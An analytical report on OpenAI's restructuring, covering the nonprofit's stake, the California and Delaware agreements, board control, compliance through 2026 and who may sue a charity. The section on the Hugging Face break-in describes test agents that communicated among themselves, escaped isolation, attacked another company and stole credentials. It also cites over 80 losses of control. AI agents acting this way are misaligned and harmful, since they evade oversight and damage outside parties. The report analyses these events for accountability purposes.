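Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19 percent of OpenAI's most recent valuation or 9 percent of the higher one it was then seeking. In October, a stake of 9 to 19 percent would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion. Most of the rise from $30 billion to $130 billion may therefore reflect OpenAI's growth, but at least $35 billion of it came from a larger share of the company. The nonprofit also kept control, which it would have lost under the January plan.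 Nobody has published enough about the negotiations to show who obtained these much better terms.

Under the earlier structure, the nonprofit owned only about 2 percent of the subsidiary in the ordinary sense, according to a 2023 report, but it was also entitled to all profit above the caps on what investors and employees could receive. The table assumes that those caps totaled $3 trillion and shows roughly what the nonprofit would get from different amounts of total profit under the old and new structures, ignoring any later dilution of its stake.

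| Total profit paid out over time | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $4 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.04 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $27 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

The $3 trillion figure is an illustration, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps' total. Whatever the true total, the nonprofit gains from the exchange unless total profits exceed the investors' limit by about a third, and beyond that point it loses a great deal. Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to imagine OpenAI being worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit and less than 1 percent to Microsoft.

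A charity that wanted dependable income could reasonably make this trade, and Hershey's trustees wanted to sell for a similar reason. But OpenAI had created the caps in case it became extremely successful. Altman once said that OpenAI might capture most of the world's future wealth, which "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The nonprofit's mission is to make AGI benefit everyone, so its claim in that unlikely case mattered more to it than the same claim would to an ordinary investor.

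The nonprofit also received a *warrant*, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6 percent a year. The further the price exceeds that level when the warrant expires, the more stock the nonprofit gets. The Information reported that at a valuation of $5 trillion, the nonprofit could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The warrant restores part of what the nonprofit lost by giving up the caps, but outsiders cannot calculate how much because OpenAI has not said how much stock the nonprofit would get.

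Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raises another concern, that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when the public might need caution. A foundation with $130 billion in a single company already has that incentive. The warrant strengthens it somewhat, because the warrant may be worth nothing if the company's growth is good but not exceptional.

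Some critics thought the nonprofit should also have been paid for its control of the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that control alone was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company, and called the deal the greatest theft in human history. In 2024, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had estimated that control was worth $30 billion or more. This argument was strong against the December plan but is weaker against the final one, because the nonprofit still appoints the directors. However, the nonprofit did give up direct management of the business, and could fairly have asked for something in return.

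Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction, and the nonprofit's board had its own financial advisers. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), by two members of the coalition that petitioned Bonta, is therefore too broad in saying that no independent appraiser confirmed the price was fair. But Jennings's announcement gives neither Moelis's conclusion nor a valuation. In the memorandum, Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

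The states may well have had convincing evidence, but the public has seen neither a valuation nor the terms of the caps and the warrant, so it cannot compare them. California's Blue Cross settlement was easier to judge because the charities received the insurer's entire value. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both states to reject any plan that gave the nonprofit only a large stake, arguing that the whole enterprise was already operating as a business.

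### The two agreements side by side

California's memorandum and Delaware's statement are nearly identical in substance. The table lists their main terms, based on the comparison of clauses by Not For Private Gain (2026).

| What OpenAI agreed to | California clause | Delaware clause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | 1 | None |
| Let the nonprofit appoint and remove the company's directors | 2 | 1 |
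| Give the company the nonprofit's mission | 3 | 2 |
| Obtain the nonprofit's approval for six kinds of decision | 7 | 5 |
| Have directors weigh only the mission on safety and security | 8 | 6 |
| Keep a safety committee that can halt releases | 9–11 | 7–9 |
| Continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others | 12 | 10 |
| Give the nonprofit staff, technology and services for free | 13 | 11 |
| Have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | 14 | 12 |
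| Have a majority of independent directors at the company | 15 | 13 |
| Publish a report on the mission every year | 17 | 15 |
| Meet regularly with the attorney general | 18 | 16 |
| Give 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 |

Only California obtained a clause on headquarters. The clause has a proper charitable purpose, because Bonta's authority over OpenAI depends on the company's ties to California and its departure could have weakened his supervision. OpenAI executives had reportedly suggested that the company might leave the state if it did not get its way. The memorandum also introduces the clause with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, so critics could object that an attorney general should not use a charity's assets to bargain for local jobs, as Mike Fisher did for the town of Hershey.

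### Control of the company

Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but both the nonprofit and the stockholders can remove them. News reports often missed this difference. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

This danger is small for now. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against removing a director, the other stockholders would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares to succeed. If new share issues reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15 percent, they would need 78 percent. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement, so investors could not use a removal to install a director they preferred.

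The company needs the nonprofit's advance written approval to change the mission or the governance guidelines, sell itself or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N shares, or weaken the rights those shares carry. With some exceptions for Class B shares, it also needs this approval to create other stock that can vote on directors. These approval rights guard against the kind of dilution that could cost an ordinary controlling stockholder its majority.

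The list does not include the company's budget, partnerships, lobbying, or product prices and design, so the nonprofit can influence these only through its choice of directors. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board could have made such decisions itself. The nonprofit also lost its claim to govern AGI, which OpenAI had once reserved for it and had excluded from Microsoft's rights under their agreement.

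One of the better terms requires the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, though the nonprofit's board has to ask for them. If the two disagree about what is needed, the board decides. This term could matter a great deal, because part-time directors cannot evaluate an advanced AI model without expert help.

The nonprofit's directors decide whether to use any of these powers, and when the agreements took effect, eight of the nine, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The states required only one more nonprofit-only director within a year, so most of the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors would still be company directors themselves.

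OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and the business together and to "avoid fragmented governance". Altman's dismissal in 2023 shows why it might worry about conflict between a nonprofit board and a business. Todor Markov, a former employee, pointed out that the nonprofit's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Page Hedley, the former employee behind Not For Private Gain, thought the overlap seriously undermined the power to hire and fire.

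Hedley has the better argument about everyday oversight. A director who has approved a product launch as good for the company is unlikely to object to it later on behalf of the nonprofit. The agreements require annual training on the difference between the two roles, provided by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. This training may help conscientious directors notice conflicts, but it does not remove them.

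The promise of an independent majority is also weaker than it sounds, because the company's board has discretion over who counts as independent. Employees and managers are excluded, but the board decides whether any other interest "could compromise their judgment". According to research by two watchdog groups, three directors whom OpenAI considers independent ran businesses that were its customers or could benefit from its work. If those three and Altman were not counted as independent, only four of the company's eight directors would have been, one short of a majority.

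### Safety and the power to halt a release

An ordinary PBC must weigh its public benefit against profit. On "safety and security issues", however, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission and ignore any cost to stockholders. Critics and officials both consider this the most important clause. If a model seemed dangerous, directors could vote to delay it without neglecting a duty to investors, and would break the rule if they voted to release it for the revenue.

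Neither agreement defines a safety or security issue, except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee does. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon clearly raises such an issue, but a decision to make a chatbot more engaging is harder to classify because it affects both revenue and users' mental health. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict. North Carolina's dispute with HCA over the word "discontinue" shows that an undefined term can keep a state in court for years.

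The committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can require safety measures or stop a release, even when the release falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the information its directors get. According to the California Attorney General, the company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

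This power over conduct is stronger than any in the hospital agreements. A hospital's seller had to go to court after the buyer closed a ward, but OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a model release before it happens. An order not to release a model is also much easier to carry out than an order to keep a hospital open.

The committee's authority comes from a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The contract must preserve the committee's earlier practice, which is also not public. California receives a copy of the contract and notice of any important change to the committee's authority, so Bonta's staff can check more than outsiders can. Only the committee's chair must stay off the company's board, so the other members can also be directors who approve the company's business plans.

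Critics and supporters also differ over a clause requiring the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from its earlier years. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain welcomed it as a renewed commitment but conceded that the promise would be legally binding only if it appeared in the certificate of incorporation, which it does not. The attorneys general could cite the charter to show what the mission means, but they would have trouble persuading a judge to order OpenAI to help a competitor.

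The clause on teenagers is the weakest. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but it named no measures, and even a very small effort might satisfy the clause. This was a modest result given how forcefully the attorneys general had written in September about the deaths.

### What "no objection" means

The attorneys general stated that they did not object to the recapitalization, telling OpenAI and its investors that they would not sue to stop this particular transaction. Neither state formally approved it, because neither state's law requires consent to such a deal.

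Bonta relied on information from OpenAI when he promised not to challenge the transaction. His promise holds only if that information left out nothing material and no important change in OpenAI's business made it outdated. If OpenAI misled him about the value of the nonprofit's stake, for example, he could argue that he was free to challenge the transaction. His conditions also required the nonprofit's board to approve the deal, which it did unanimously.

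In the final clause he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". The most sensible reading is that his promise not to object still holds, even though the clause read alone would seem to cancel it. He could not then attack the recapitalization itself if the facts were as OpenAI described them, but he could sue over a promise OpenAI breaks, a later transaction or a breach of duty by the nonprofit's directors. Jennings also made her decision conditional on OpenAI's commitments and kept the right to go to court. She told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

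Under the Kirby opinion, an attorney general's decision not to object counts as ratifying a conflicted deal, so OpenAI could cite the opinion against anyone who later attacked the 2025 terms in Delaware. Aguilar and Bracy nevertheless warn investors that a court or another regulator could require the company to give the nonprofit more stock. That is possible because the agreements bind only their parties, but a judge would probably hesitate to reopen a price that two attorneys general had examined for a year.

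The agreements also contain no finding that the restructuring would advance OpenAI's mission, though critics thought the law required one. Legal experts told Lovely that OpenAI should have had to prove this. Judge Fried applied a similar test to the Manhattan eye hospital. OpenAI's best answer was that without new capital it would fall behind companies that had no charitable mission. A court might have accepted this, but it would first have asked whether OpenAI could raise the same money with the caps in place. In the memorandum, Bonta addressed the deal's financial fairness and set conditions on how OpenAI would pursue its mission, but he did not find that the deal would advance that mission.

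### Enforcement, and what the states did not get

Both parties accepted the San Francisco Superior Court's authority over any dispute, so California can enforce the memorandum there. This was a gain for California because in May OpenAI's lawyers had declined to discuss how far Bonta's powers extended over a Delaware corporation. The memorandum also has no end date, and neither party can terminate it without the other's written consent. By contrast, most of Steward's promises about its Massachusetts hospitals had expired by the time the company failed.

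Senior managers must also be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Bonta's office had to rely on newspapers to learn of the plan in 2024, and these terms should help it hear about the next one earlier.

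Neither agreement gives the state a veto. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a sale of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its own Class N rights or a move out of the state. If Attorney General Bonta objects, he must persuade a judge to stop it, whereas a California hospital that wants to sell to a for-profit buyer must wait for his consent. The notice period does not begin until the nonprofit has supplied all the material facts, and the nonprofit must pay for the experts Bonta hires to study them. Three weeks can be enough time to get an injunction, since Pennsylvania's attorney general won one against the Hershey sale 12 days after he asked for it.

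The memorandum sets no penalties either. If OpenAI published no annual report or failed to add the second nonprofit-only director, California would have to sue for an order to comply. A judge could punish OpenAI for contempt only if it disobeyed that order. Bonta could instead have sought an assurance of voluntary compliance, under which the first breach can be contempt. The nonprofit is also the only party to the memorandum besides Bonta, although many of the promises concern what the company will do. California would therefore most naturally enforce those promises by making the nonprofit use its control over the company.

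The nonprofit could lose that control. It can appoint directors and exercise its approval rights only while it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up those shares. Control doesn't depend on whether the nonprofit owns ordinary stock, so the board could surrender control without selling any. A defender of this arrangement could reply that directors need some freedom because keeping the Class N shares might one day harm the mission, and that giving them away without good reason would breach the directors' duty. Jennings could also rely on the Kirby opinion, under which a charity has no power to do anything that clearly threatens its goals. But a board made up mostly of the company's own directors would decide first, and the state would have about three weeks to stop it.

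## Have the OpenAI agreements held since 2025?

OpenAI has kept most of the promises that outsiders can check, such as keeping its headquarters in California and adding a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Its promises about how the company behaves are mostly in dispute or impossible to check without internal records. The hardest test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Delaware responded with a subpoena, but California sued under laws that apply to any business, whether or not a charity controls it.

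### What outsiders can confirm

The most thorough check comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. It reviewed 20 commitments in the two agreements, using information public by September. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and the other four partial, uncertain or still to be decided. It did not accuse OpenAI of clearly breaking any commitment.

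That restraint makes the audit more credible because its signers are not neutral. One of the five, Tyler Whitmer, also represents the plaintiffs in a private suit against OpenAI and other AI developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that petitioned Bonta in 2025, has been harsher. It appears to be behind the *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026, which concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

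The table sorts the main commitments by what the public evidence shows, including events since the September audit.

| Status | Commitment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Headquarters in California | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
| Kept | Nonprofit's power to appoint and remove directors | It still holds the Class N shares |
| Kept | Same mission for company and nonprofit | OpenAI has announced no change |
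| Kept | Publication of the OpenAI Charter | It is still on OpenAI's website |
| Kept | Second nonprofit-only director | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Kept | Safety committee's power to delay models | Its chair testified to two formal delays |
| Disputed | Only the mission counts on safety | The July 2026 break-in |
| Disputed | Measures to protect teenagers | OpenAI has added some, but Florida has sued |
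| Disputed | Free staff and services for the nonprofit | No visible staff for overseeing the company |
| Disputed | Majority of independent directors | Several run businesses that buy from OpenAI |
| Disputed | Timely information for California | Bonta alleges that OpenAI withheld it |
| Unverifiable | Safety committee's approval right | The contract is private |
| Unverifiable | Nonprofit's approval of six kinds of decision | No such decision is known |
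| Unverifiable | 21 days' notice of major changes | No such change is known |
| Unverifiable | Conflict rules and independent committees | OpenAI has published no details |
| Unverifiable | Annual training for directors on both boards | Nothing is public |
| Unclear | Annual report on the mission | None by September 2026; due in late October |

The annual report was the states' main remedy for this lack of information. But the agreements do not specify what it must contain, so the public could learn very little even from a report published on time. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how it interprets "safety and security", when the safety committee has delayed a model, and which directors it considers independent. OpenAI could answer these questions without revealing anything about its technology.

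The clause on teenagers is so loose that OpenAI has probably complied with it. Florida's attorney general sued over ChatGPT's safety in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight more states filed on October 14, many of whose claims echo an earlier case against Meta. Those states may well prove that OpenAI's protections are inadequate without proving that it broke the clause.

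### The second nonprofit-only director

On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at the company, only to the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested that OpenAI made it for publicity during an uproar over its safety practices.

Christiano clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarized as at least two directors who will not serve on the company's board. California's memorandum is worded slightly differently, requiring "at least one current NFP director" besides Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, then a newcomer does not count, and one of the eight people on both boards had to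 leave the company's board. Delaware's parallel clause makes it more likely that a newcomer counts, but the stricter reading would have done more to separate the boards.

OpenAI had also added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors (82 percent) now sit on the company's board, compared with eight of nine (89 percent) a year earlier. Those nine can still easily outvote the other two. Christiano will probably have more influence through his expertise than his vote. He can also ask for documents and record his objections in the minutes, where an attorney general could later find them.

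Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of the directors now have business ties that could affect their judgment. OpenAI can reply that Altman is the only director who works for the company, and that the agreements let the company's board decide who is independent. Being a customer is also a fairly mild conflict, because a bank wants good products soon and at a low price but does not earn more when OpenAI does.

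### Did OpenAI drop "safety" from its mission?

The *OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of quietly removing safety from its nonprofit mission during the restructuring. The word disappeared from the short mission description in the nonprofit's federal tax return. The legally binding mission is in the certificate of incorporation. Before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted that mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", wording that did not mention safety either.

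The memorandum protects the version of the mission in the certificate, and *Not For Private Gain* found no change to that version. The accusation is fair about how OpenAI describes itself but wrong about the mission a court would enforce. Safety has legal force mainly through the separate mission-only rule for the company's directors.

The *OpenAI Report Card* has better evidence about the company's conduct. It counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, the last, Preparedness, just before the July break-in. But the agreements don't require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

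### Directors' outside interests

Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that its leaders have large personal stakes in companies it does business with. The *OpenAI Report Card* gives these examples:

- Cerebras, a chip company, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in it.
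- Helion Energy is developing fusion power. Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion, and OpenAI has been negotiating to buy electricity from the company.
- Sierra is an OpenAI business partner. Its chief executive, Bret Taylor, chairs OpenAI's board.

Altman has more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI. Lia Russell of The Sacramento Bee reported that EyesOnOpenAI called the Cerebras contract self-dealing and asked Bonta to investigate it. A House committee opened its own investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

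These holdings are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove wrongdoing. As in the Kirby case, a deal with a conflicted director can stand if independent directors approve it or if it is fair. The critics' evidence covers who owns shares in Cerebras, but not who approved the contract or whether OpenAI overpaid.

If OpenAI did overpay, the charity would bear part of the cost. Overpaying by 5 percent on a $20 billion contract would cost OpenAI $1 billion, and about $260 million of that would fall on the nonprofit through its 26 percent stake. The agreements offer little protection because supply contracts do not need the nonprofit's approval. The main safeguard is the company's unpublished conflict-of-interest policy. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who abused their position, but Altman, D'Angelo and Taylor sit on both boards.

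In a May 2026 letter, EyesOnOpenAI also asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group. The valuation would be useful mainly if it assessed whether the nonprofit's shares and warrant were a fair exchange for its old claim to profits above the caps, since the stock market would soon put a price on the shares anyway.

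### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack into computers. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in isolated test environments. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions, stole internal credentials and copied private code.

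According to Not For Private Gain, whose account is based largely on OpenAI's disclosures, OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the attack. Agents had been leaving messages for each other on an internal board since May 12. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The software that monitors models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realize that its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

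All this is strong evidence of poor safety practice, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the agreements. The rule to consider only the mission on safety questions applies to directors, but employees made the known decisions of June and July. To prove a breach, a state would have to show that directors considered a safety question and let profit influence them. The state could also argue that directors neglected their general duty to oversee the company, but it would need to know what they had been told.

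The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release did not help, because these agents did their damage before any release. The committee could still have demanded better monitoring or an end to the tests if it had known about the warning signs. OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee about them.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not pushed back. Some of those delays may have come before the agreements, because the committee has had its authority since September 2024 and the quoted testimony doesn't include dates. After the break-in, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

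OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee ordered the training pauses that followed, approved them or heard about them afterward. On August 18 OpenAI said it was slowing training because a new model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. It paused again from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pauses suggest that OpenAI will accept some delay for safety, but both came after something had gone wrong.

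OpenAI had also not kept its written rules up to date. It promised to review the *Preparedness Framework* at least once a year, but in September 2026 the current version still dated from April 2025. That version does not mention the committee's power to stop a model that the company's own thresholds would allow. In it, OpenAI also said it would add safeguards for "critical" models before any model reached that level, but it was still writing them after it had classified Astra as critical.

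Kolter's committee of part-time directors relies on help the company must supply, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and in September it still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That accurately describes who does the daily work, but it leaves out the committee. If the nonprofit's chair sees it mainly as a source of grants, its board may never ask for the staff it is entitled to.

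### Subpoenas from the states

States with no part in the agreements were among the first to react to the break-in. Fifteen of them demanded an explanation in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24.

Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena about a month later. Delaware's Department of Justice then served its own subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. A subpoena only demands information, but Delaware is well placed to use it because both boards owe their duties under Delaware law. Jennings could therefore ask what the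 directors knew about the tests and when.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

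OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He said the company takes the problem seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. His point about other labs is partly right, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to outside systems without permission. But OpenAI's directors have to put the mission first on safety, whatever the company's competitors do.

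The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but no charity law. The opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum, although some of the allegations are close to what it covers. The complaint alleges a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which the mission-only rule was meant to prevent. Bonta also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information". He could have presented that as a breach of contract, because OpenAI promised his office "timely information about its operations" in the memorandum.

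The laws Bonta chose have advantages for the state. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so he can rely on what OpenAI did and what it told customers. He doesn't have to prove what directors were thinking, or persuade a judge that a test of an unreleased model is a "safety and security issue". He can also sue the company directly, even though it did not sign the memorandum.

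Unlike the memorandum, the Unfair Competition Law also provides for penalties, of up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. The limit would be $200,000, very little for OpenAI, if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, but it could be very large if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled.

Under public nuisance law, a judge who finds that OpenAI's testing threatens a considerable number of people can order the company to remove the threat, for example by isolating its tests properly. OpenAI can answer that its agents harmed particular companies, not the public at large, and that it has already changed how it tests. Bonta replies that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything connected to the internet.

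These laws are less suited to repairing the charity's oversight. Bonta could win penalties and an order for safer testing without the nonprofit gaining any independent directors or safety specialists. He is also in an awkward position because he is responsible for protecting the Foundation's charitable assets while suing it for penalties. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for charity, and a penalty on the company would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares.

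Bonta's choice makes sense if his main aim is to stop dangerous tests. It also leaves him free to enforce the memorandum later. A clause in the memorandum preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, so OpenAI cannot use the agreement as a defense in this case. Disputes over the memorandum also go to the same court. If the suit continues, Bonta can demand internal records, which might reveal whether the safety committee knew about the tests. He would then have much better evidence for a case under charity law.

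### What a public share offering would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026 (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and pushed the offering back to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December the company expected to sell shares in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

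At that valuation, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $325 billion. The Foundation could sell shares more easily once they traded publicly, which would let it give more away. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5 percent of its stake, which Not For Private Gain valued at nearly $200 billion. A typical private foundation has to spend about 5 percent of its assets each year.

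Selling ordinary shares would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the nonprofit would still hold its Class N shares. If the company issued new shares equal to 5 percent of the enlarged total, the nonprofit's stake would fall from 26 to 24.7 percent, making it only slightly easier for the other stockholders to remove a director.

The nonprofit could lose more under a different proposal. OpenAI has suggested that AI companies give the federal government 5 percent of their equity, but by September it had not said whose shares it would give. If all the shares came from the nonprofit, its stake would fall to 21 percent, a loss of about $62 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking.

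The greater risk to the nonprofit's control is that investors or their bankers will ask for changes to the Class N shares before the offering. The nonprofit would have to approve any change that reduced its rights, and California would get 21 days' notice. But the memorandum does not require notice of an ordinary share offering, so Bonta would have to raise it at his regular meetings with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm publicly that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive.

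An offering could also make the agreements easier to check. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its governing documents and major contracts, and disclose significant dealings with its directors. Outsiders might then learn who sits on the company's committees, how it decides whether a director is independent, and how it handled the Cerebras contract.

But a public share price would also make caution look more expensive. If OpenAI were worth $1.25 trillion and its shares fell 4 percent on news of a delayed model, stockholders would lose $50 billion on paper, including about $13 billion for the nonprofit. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore such a loss.

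## Can anyone else sue if the attorney general does not?

Members of the public usually cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, but some others can, including the charity's own directors, some donors, people with a special stake in the charity, and private parties whom the attorney general authorizes. Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor and his case reached trial, but the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. Stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a separate right to sue, which helps the charity only when their interests match the charity's.

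### Why the public cannot sue

To bring a claim in court, a person must have *standing*, which normally requires a personal stake in the outcome. A charity serves the public at large, so one member of the public has no more at stake than any other. Howard Hughes's cousin was removed from the dispute over the medical institute for lack of standing, and the doctors who first tried to stop the sale of the Manhattan eye hospital failed for the same reason.

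The rule also has practical reasons. If each of the Milton Hershey School's thousands of graduates and neighbors could sue over any decision they disliked, the school would have to spend money on lawyers, and someone with a weak case could harass it into a settlement. Plaintiffs might also want incompatible things. In 2025 one coalition wanted OpenAI's assets to go to other charities, while another campaign wanted the existing nonprofit to stay in charge. An attorney general can choose between such demands, but private plaintiffs suing in different courts might win contradictory orders.

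If only the attorney general can sue, nobody corrects a breach when the attorney general is busy, mistaken or unwilling. Courts have therefore made exceptions for people who know the charity well and are few enough not to overwhelm it with lawsuits.

### Fellow directors

The leading case on suits by directors is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 California Supreme Court decision. A minority of the college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The court let them proceed, finding "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power", as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounts in *Musk v. Altman* (2026). The *Holt* court was worried about harassing lawsuits from the general public, but trustees are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs.

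California later codified this right in Section 5142 of its Corporations Code. A single director or officer of a charity can sue over a breach of charitable trust, and so can anyone with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. (A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if the charity misuses it.) Those who sue must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

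Directors can see the charity's records, which makes them the best-informed plaintiffs. But a board's wrongdoing has usually been approved by a majority, and that same majority can vote a dissenter off the board. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that a director who has already sued can continue the case after losing her seat. Otherwise, the directors she was suing could have ended the case by voting her off the board.

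### The Hershey alumni

Courts also allow suits by people with a "special interest" in a charity. Pennsylvania's judges had accepted two such plaintiffs before the Hershey alumni tried to sue. One was a historical society that a chapel was trying to evict from the building they shared. The same person had founded both. The other was a Catholic diocese whose bishop helped choose the winners of a foundation's scholarships.

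The Orphans' Court dismissed a case brought by the Milton Hershey School Alumni Association for lack of standing, despite the association's close ties to the school and its role in the dispute. Graduates and a former superintendent founded the association in 1930 at Milton Hershey's direction. Its complaints prompted the attorney general to investigate the trust, and it paid part of the cost. In 2002 the investigation produced an agreement between the state, the school and the trust company that restricted conflicts of interest among the trust's managers. A year later the same parties modified the agreement so heavily that they essentially canceled it, and the association asked the court to restore the original.

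The Commonwealth Court reversed that decision by four votes to three. Pellegrini (2005) wrote the majority opinion, *In Re Milton Hershey School*, which let the alumni sue. In 2002 he had thought the attorney general's intervention in the fight over the sale of Hershey Foods went too far. Colins, who had upheld that intervention, dissented from the 2005 decision. The majority considered how unusual the challenged acts were, whether there was misconduct, whether the attorney general was available and effective, how the plaintiffs were connected to the charity, and any other circumstances particular to the case. It was troubled that the school was serving fewer children while the trust held more than $5 billion.

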